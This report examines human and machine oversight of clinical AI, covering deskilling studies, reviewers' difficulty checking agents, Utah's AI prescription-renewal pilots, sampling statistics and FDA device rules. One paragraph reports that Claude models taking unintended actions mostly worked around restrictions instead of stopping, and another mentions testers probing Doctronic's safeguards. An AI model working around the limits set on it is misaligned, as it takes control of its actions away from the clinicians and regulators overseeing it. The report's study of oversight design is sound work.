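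### Skill loss in colonoscopy

A reviewer has to be able to recognize the right answer, and long use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In one trial of 685 patients, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

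Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, 795 in the three months before the centers introduced AI software and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, AI exposure was still associated with a lower rate in an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex.

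The study was observational and did not randomly assign centers to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the season or the kind of patient doctors examined without AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The Polish team also stressed this limitation and asked for more research, according to Scimex.

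In a later Norwegian trial, neither less experienced nor more experienced doctors found polyps at a significantly lower rate after AI was removed than before it was introduced. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among doctors with fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the more experienced, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

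This trial also has weaknesses. The less experienced doctors gained practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and one of them performed only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect is real but fades after doctors stop using the software. Even then, a hospital that uses AI every day would have a problem, because its clinicians would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the software failed.

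### Reviewing twenty steps instead of one answer

The studies so far asked people to review one rating, diagnosis or message at a time, whereas an AI agent carries out a chain of actions. To prepare a patient's discharge, it might look up the patient's weight and kidney function, calculate a dose, write the prescription, book a blood test and send a letter to the family doctor. If it uses an outdated weight, the dose, prescription and letter will be consistent with one another but wrong. The reviewer has to check the first step to find the error, and by then the agent may already have sent the letter.

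Errors also accumulate over a chain of steps, such as those in a robot's operation. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 33% of chains contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). If a reviewer checks every step and catches 60% of the errors, about 15% of chains still contain one, compared with 0.8% of single outputs. Some of those errors will be trivial, but the reviewer does not know in advance which ones.

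*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check the work of an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, employees of a technology company used the agent for everyday tasks. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to compile a list of recipes, and ten of twelve to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. One participant read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

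The team then tried to make the agent's work easier to check. Among three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. The final version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

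These were small studies of low-stakes, nonclinical tasks. A physician reading through an agent's log would probably have similar difficulty, perhaps more if patients are waiting. Ghafouri's experiment suggested that reviewers need to see the agent's actions as well as its final draft, but reviewers who see everything may have too much to read.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people get worse at supervising AI agents over time. An agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Users who approve one harmless request after another stop paying attention (approval fatigue). Because they rarely need to step in, they also lose track of what the agent is doing and, eventually, the skills they would need to correct it. This is a position paper that reports no new experiment, and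 several of its examples come from programmers who supervise coding agents. Still, each step in the argument has some support, and the colonoscopy study from Poland suggests that the loss of skills could also occur in medicine.

Using several agents does not necessarily help. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* that clinicians may defer to a group of agents because the agents agree with one another. Agents built on the same model can easily agree because they make the same mistake.

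Clinicians expect to do much of this checking themselves. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The interviewees hoped that agents would reduce routine paperwork but thought that monitoring and verification might take its place. Their answers were mostly predictions, since agents are still rare on the wards.

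### Making review stronger

The EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but the 2025 trial suggests that knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough to prevent that bias. Hospitals can also change how clinicians review AI output.

One way to help clinicians catch an AI's errors is to ask for their own judgment first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, particularly when the AI's explanation came first. With the potassium agent, a physician could look at the blood test and enter a dose before seeing the agent's draft of 40 mEq. If the two differed, the physician would know to look again. This works for a few important decisions, but a physician who did it for all 20 steps of a task would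 have done the whole job by hand.

Another option is to display how uncertain the AI's advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each piece of advice, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other types of language model. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

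That is a worthwhile gain for a simple change to the screen, but it may be smaller in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so other models had a good chance of recognizing them. In real use, all the models may make the same error, and the light would then be green beside wrong advice. Written explanations are a weaker safeguard. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones.

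A hospital could plant test cases to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, instead of assuming a rate. It could occasionally add a faulty draft for a fictitious patient to the queue, record whether the reviewer stops it, and block it automatically if the reviewer does not. The faults should resemble real ones, including cases in which the agent wrongly does nothing, because testing only obvious errors would overstate the rate.

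A precise estimate of how often reviewers catch errors requires many test cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by interrupting the long run of correct answers that builds trust, but the studies above used them only to measure performance.

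None of this will help much if reviewers have no time. A physician with 60 drafts and half an hour has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the physician can check only 15 and will sign the other 45 after a glance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people out of the reviewer's role and training them to recognize their own fatigue. A hospital could also cap the number of drafts per reviewer, though it would then need more reviewers or fewer drafts. Otherwise it has to decide openly which cases get a full check, perhaps by sampling, instead of leaving that choice to whoever is behind schedule. In the MASAI trial, for example, only mammograms with the highest score went to a second radiologist.

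## What can replace a clinician's check of every case?

Hospitals have five main alternatives to a clinician's check of every case: limits on what the AI may do, rules that make it hand difficult cases to a person, delayed review in batches, checks on a sample of finished cases, and a second AI that supervises the first. Each lets some errors through, so a hospital would need to combine several. The clearest test of this approach is in Utah, where companies use AI to prescribe drugs and physicians are due to review less of the AI's work as evidence builds up. But as of October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal in the state's first prescribing pilot, so its later stages remain untested.

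### Utah's pilots and the rules the state set aside

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company that the state will not enforce particular rules against it for up to 12 months, while the company submits monthly data. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

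Doctronic, a New York company, received the first of these agreements for prescribing. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and cannot start a drug or change a dose. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline physicians merely for being named as the prescriber. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including one on keeping patients' medical records, but patients kept their right to sue.

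Utah could not waive federal law, so its pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health, and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

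Legion Health has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's agreement goes further by letting its app write a patient's first prescription for acne. The app scores the acne from photographs of the face, then uses that score and the patient's medical history to choose from eight creams and gels. It opened to patients in Utah on October 5, 2026, according to HealthDay (2026). All three companies are supposed to start by having cases reviewed before the AI acts, then move to review afterward, and finally to review of only a sample.

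| Pilot | Physician approves every case | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Physician reviews a sample | Agreement required between AI and physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
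| Nolla Health, acne | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to hand the patient to a physician. The Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's conditions come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The UK is discussing staged authorization, a similar idea.

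Under the agreement, Doctronic could at first move to the next stage after 250 patients in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move. This is a clear improvement, since a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence that the system can handle blood thinners. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company said physicians would check 10% of cases in the next stage, but the agreement requires them to review every one.

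Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve each prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The pilot's first 12-month term was due to end that month, and the state says any extension needs a new decision.

Two other companies received agreements in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions from a list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises. The state also signed master agreements with its largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. These agreements cover matters such as data privacy and AI governance, and let individual departments propose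 pilots, which the state would still have to approve. The companies' pilots are for people at home, but the master agreements could bring the Utah approach into hospitals.

### Limits on what the AI may do

A limit on actions can prevent harm even when the AI's judgment is wrong. In deciding what to allow, the Utah office considers how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. Acne cream is low-risk by both measures because its most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who reacts badly can stop using it. A blood thinner is riskier because it can cause bleeding in the brain, from which a patient may never recover.

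Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Renewing the same drug at the same dose is safer than starting a new one, since the patient has usually tolerated it so far. Shorter renewals also limit the risk if a drug has become unsuitable, because a 30-day supply exposes the patient to it for a third as long as a 90-day supply. But they mean more requests, and each request is another chance for a patient to run out of medication.

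The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that some drugs on the list needed tighter limits. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets.

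The memorandum is inconsistent about the remaining drugs. It lists the exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as one of the pilot's safeguards, and concludes that access to patients' full medical records would add only modest safety. But it also proposes requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory results for patients on blood thinners. These drugs evidently need monitoring, so the pilot's drug list was less cautious than the memorandum suggests.

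Limits are useful only if the AI cannot get around them. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that when its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An instruction to the model is therefore a weak safeguard. Separate software should hold the list of permitted drugs and reject any other order, whatever the agent writes.

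Testers looking for ways around Doctronic's safeguards found possible vulnerabilities to people who deliberately try to mislead the system, according to an outside report cited in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances.

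A hospital could set similar limits for the potassium agent. It might let the agent order up to 40 mEq by mouth, but only if a blood test from the past few hours shows low potassium and the patient's kidneys work normally. The ordering system would block anything else, including every infusion. These limits would stop a tenfold overdose or an order without a blood test, but not an ordinary dose ordered for the wrong patient if that patient also had low potassium.

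### Handing difficult cases to a person

Deferral lets physicians concentrate on difficult cases. Doctronic's software must defer if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if symptoms suggest a problem with the drug. Legion's software must defer if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Patients in both pilots can ask for a human reviewer, and pharmacists can send any Doctronic renewal back to a physician.

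In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended approving 72 of every 100 renewal requests and deferred the other 28, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered about 19 of the 28 deferrals appropriate and the other 9 overly cautious. If these rates held in the final stage, physicians would see the 28 deferred cases and a 10% sample of the other 72, or about 35 cases instead of all 100.

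Fewer deferrals would save more time but let more doubtful cases through. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's office welcomed the system's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. The office also says that its agreements give companies no incentive to defer less. That claim is hard to accept fully, because a company that has to pay physicians will normally save money when they handle fewer cases.

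A more basic weakness is that software can't defer because of a fact it doesn't have. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. If a patient feels well but has dangerously low blood pressure or kidneys that have started to fail, they may answer every question honestly and the software would still have no reason to defer.

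A full medical record might contain the missing measurement, but a Surescripts record shows only which drugs pharmacies have supplied. In its May memorandum, the office considered requiring either access to a patient's medical record or a free telehealth visit. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record why any refuse. The office was concerned that a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That concern is reasonable, but these people are also the least likely to have had a recent check, so the missing information may matter most for them.

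### How often physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI

Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

The 97% figure is too high because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so only objections could be overturned. If the second physician had also reviewed the approvals, they would probably have objected to a few. The second opinions do show that physicians often disagree about renewals. On these figures, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the objections.

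This is why the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says companies should publish how often physician reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other. For Doctronic, the two rates were about the same, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That is encouraging, although a disagreement about a blood thinner matters much more than one about a harmless allergy tablet. The state also had each disagreement graded for risk, and the early ones ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

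The state had earlier said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched physicians' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote and the company cited in its application. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The pilot's 91% is the better guide, because treating a new complaint in urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term drug.

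An agreement rate of 91% would be too low for Legion or Nolla to advance, and even 97% would fall short of Legion's requirement. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum, which leaves the decision to the office. Setting a minimum before the results arrive would be better, as the state did in the later agreements.

The early data also came from a small number of cases that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The state has started an independent review. It should check whether the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, because if they did, automation bias could have inflated the agreement rate.

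### Delayed review in batches

Physicians can save time by letting an AI interview patients and reviewing its work afterward. Google tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a version of its interviewing system, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The AI questions the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these later, possibly several cases in one sitting, and can edit them before the patient receives any advice.

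The study used 60 simulated cases, with actors as patients, to compare the AI with primary care physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI and both groups were barred from giving advice, and other physicians reviewed their work. The AI took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were better too. Review took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

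The comparison probably underrates the clinicians, because they were not allowed to advise patients during the interview, as they normally would. It is still good evidence that an AI can prepare a case well enough for a physician to decide it later. Because the physician must approve every case before the patient receives advice, this is still review before action. The physician can do it at a more convenient time, but the risk of missing errors is the same.

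Nolla's second stage is a larger step, because the patient gets the prescription first and a physician reviews it within about a week. That delay is usually acceptable for an acne cream but could be too long for a blood thinner. For the potassium agent, even a review the next morning might be too late.

A reviewer who checks cases in batches may notice a pattern that scattered checks could miss. Suppose Nolla's app issues 40 prescriptions a week and an update makes it skip the question about pregnancy. A physician who reads all 40 on Friday would have a good chance of noticing that none records an answer. But all 40 patients might already have the drug, and the company would have to contact each one. Limiting the number of prescriptions issued between reviews would keep such a recall small.

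### How many good results are enough?

The Utah stages depend on counting good results, but the counts are too small to rule out rare serious errors. If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, 250 cases would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), the usual cutoff for ruling a rate out. When reviewers find no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

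| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, one drug group) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Legion, first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real rates may be far lower. But the limits hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only 60%, the limit after 250 clean cases would be about 2% instead of 1.2%. Later patients and software versions must also resemble the ones tested. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A system should therefore return to an earlier stage after a major update.

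Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians agree with Nolla's AI in 95 of its first 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of only 93% would still score at least 95 out of 100 about 29% of the time. The company also has evidence from internal tests, where the agreement rate was more than 96%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's medical adviser said it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough cases to be useful, but a company's own test cases may be easier than those of real patients.

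The requirement of no missed hard stops is a strong test only if many patients should trigger one. If only 5 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, the app can pass by catching those 5, and an app that misses 45% of such patients would still do so about 5% of the time. The state could test the app properly by sending it several hundred fictitious ineligible patients. It already asks companies for a test version of their product, so the extra cost should be low.

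### Checking one case in ten

Checking a random sample of cases is a good way to detect a common problem, but it leaves most individual patients unprotected. A 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including any given bad prescription. If there are 20 bad prescriptions, the chance of including at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), but the sample includes only two on average. The other 18 patients get no help unless the discovery leads someone to look for similar cases.

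With a 5% sample, the smallest that Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance of including at least one of the 20 bad prescriptions falls to about 64%. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the bad prescriptions they see, their chance of catching at least one in a 10% sample is about 71%, instead of 88%.

The number of cases sampled matters more than the percentage. If a company handles 1,000 renewals a month, a 10% sample contains 100 cases. If none of them has a serious error, the true rate could still be up to 3%, so one month's sample is weaker evidence than the 250 cases from the first stage. Combining the samples over a year gives stronger evidence, provided the software has not changed.

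Hospitals can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. A uniform 10% sample would include about 5 of them. With the same 100 reviews, physicians could check all 50, plus 50 of the other 950. The second 50 should be chosen at random, so that the reviews can also find problems nobody expected.

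Sampling can also catch errors too late. A physician who samples cases once a month may reach a bad 30-day prescription after the patient has taken most of it. Utah's rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness therefore also require severe adverse events to reach regulators within 24 hours, after which the company must return to full human review. This works for harm that a patient notices and reports, but a patient may have nothing to report if the drug isn't working, as when blood pressure stays high.

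### A second AI as supervisor

A second AI could check every case within seconds and would not get tired. Doctronic already plans for a language model to review all its patient interactions. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health has a more ambitious program, ADVOCATE, which aims to build one AI agent to care for patients with heart disease and another to monitor the first agent's work. The two agents are meant to provide round-the-clock care without a clinician involved in every exchange. ADVOCATE is still in development, so it is not yet evidence that a machine supervisor keeps patients safe.

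Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a supervisor catches 80% of them. If the supervisor also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, it sends 160 errors and 490 false alarms to a physician. The physician reviews 650 cases instead of 10,000, and the supervisor misses the other 40 errors. This would be a very good trade if the supervisor could be relied on to catch 80% of errors.

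However, the two AIs may share blind spots, especially if they use the same underlying model or the same incomplete record. If the supervisor can't recognize half of the agent's errors and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 80 of the 200 errors and misses 120. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the supervisor a different model and separate access to the patient's laboratory results. They should also show it what the agent did, because the judges in Ghafouri's experiment could not recognize many faults from the final answer alone.

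Someone also has to check the machine supervisor. A hospital could test it with planted errors, as it would test human reviewers, and can run far more of these tests because a machine doesn't tire. Physicians should also check a random sample of the cases it cleared. The FDA has also raised the separate question of whether a machine can legally count as oversight.

For simple checks, a fixed rule is better than a second language model. Software can compare a dose with a maximum, or a patient's name with the name on the label, and give the same answer every time. A second model is more useful for judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a patient's report of "feeling odd" since starting a drug should go to a physician.

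### Are renewals routine?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it was live. In a letter of April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

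The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the office could change or cancel it at any time. This was a fair defense of the current stage but a weaker answer to the board's main concern, because the pilot's purpose is to find out whether physicians can stop approving every renewal.

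The protest still had some effect. The board and the office now have a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs and arranged for an outside evaluation. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

Supporters compare the AI with the care patients actually get. According to the May memorandum, a covering clinician in many clinics works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. Failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and some patients miss doses because they cannot get a renewal in time. Staff shortages may make this worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health said that up to 40% of today's providers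 will have retired by 2035 (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

Critics reply that clinicians often discover problems during renewals. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that designs like Utah's make human review occasional instead of continuous. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practicing medicine on their own should meet very high standards, and that he doubts they can.

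The memorandum concedes to the critics that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them, while Doctronic's AI has only a conversation and a list of past prescriptions. It also accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

Both sides may be right about different patients. Someone whose physician would have checked their blood pressure and kidney function loses those checks when an AI renews the prescription, while someone who would otherwise have run out of tablets probably benefits. The state does not yet know how many patients of each kind use Doctronic, and it has no robust evidence of benefit because it postponed most measurements of benefit to later stages. It could start now by asking each patient what they would have done without the service and comparing their missed doses and hospital visits with those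 of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

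## Which rules apply in the United States?

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, states decide who may practice medicine, and hospitals choose how to supervise the AI they use. An agent that treats patients without a clinician's approval is normally a medical device, but the FDA has no guidance specific to such agents. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) contains questions but no requirements. The FDA has cleared at least one product that uses a language model to talk to patients, but the product's clinical decisions come from fixed rules.

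### When software is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. Most scheduling and bed-management programs fall outside this definition because the Act excludes administrative software. The FDA's public database listed more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

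In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress also exempted some clinical decision support. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
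4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays or retinal photographs fails the first condition, even if a physician checks every result. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third, because its users are not health professionals.

The potassium agent could qualify if it only drafts orders. The draft is a recommendation to a physician, and the screen can show the blood test result of 3.1 next to the dosing rule. If the screen showed only "40 mEq", the physician would have to trust the agent, and the software would fail the fourth condition.

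Once the agent places the order itself, it fails the third and fourth conditions, because it is no longer recommending anything to a professional and nobody reviews the basis for the order before it takes effect. Letting a nurse cancel the order probably does not restore the exemption, because the nurse is stopping an action rather than deciding whether to follow advice. The order is meant to treat a patient, so the agent is a device.

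The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The previous version, from 2022, treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could, without FDA review, name the one antibiotic that suits a patient with several allergies. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

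This change mainly helps software that gives advice, rather than agents that act. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA still considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice.

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, but not that they actually do so. Clinicians miss many mistakes they could have caught, as the experiments with planted errors showed. A company can therefore lawfully sell exempt software without showing the FDA how many of its errors clinicians catch.

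### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. A device of low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route if nothing like it is on the market (DataGuidance, 2024). If a similar device is already on the market, the maker can file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that its product is substantially equivalent to the earlier device, called the predicate.

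IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, came to market through De Novo in 2018, and makers of later systems could use it as their predicate. An agent that handles many kinds of ward work would have no obvious predicate, so its maker would probably have to start with De Novo or premarket approval. Makers can avoid this by splitting off one narrow function that resembles an existing product.

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a major change, which suits software poorly because companies update it often. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. The plan, submitted with the original application, describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result the change must achieve. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The FDA issued guidance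 on plans for AI devices in 2025.

Suppose the maker wants the potassium agent to get better at finding blood test results. The plan could allow each new version that retrieves the right result in at least 4,990 of 5,000 test records and never picks the wrong patient. Letting the agent order infusions would be a new use outside the plan, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA.

A plan works less well when the device depends on another company's language model. That company can change the model without asking the device maker, whose plan may not cover the change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that contracts cover notice of changes, control of versions and responsibility for problems. Regular testing is also necessary because a small change to a model may affect medical tasks that its developer never tested.

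### UpDoc and the missing generative device

UpDoc makes software that follows up with patients between appointments. The FDA cleared the software through a 510(k) on December 23, 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance. Innolitics describes a design in which a language model talks to the patient, fixed rules determine the clinical response, and a clinician supervises.

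This seems to conflict with press reports. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, but does not mention the clearance.

The FDA's definition probably explains the difference. A device is "GenAI-enabled" if generative AI is "integral" to its output or function, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If fixed rules make UpDoc's clinical decisions, the FDA may regard the language model as a way to communicate with the patient rather than as integral to the device. Neither the department's statement nor Innolitics' account confirms this.

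Fixed rules greatly limit what the software can do, but their safety still depends on the language model correctly recording what the patient says. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the model records 150, the rules will give the response meant for 150.

Patients can also encounter generative AI that the FDA has not authorized. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations and said it didn't need to submit the feature for review. A federal pilot called TEMPO exempts some companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

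In 2026 the FDA also gave "breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status speeds up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the device.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

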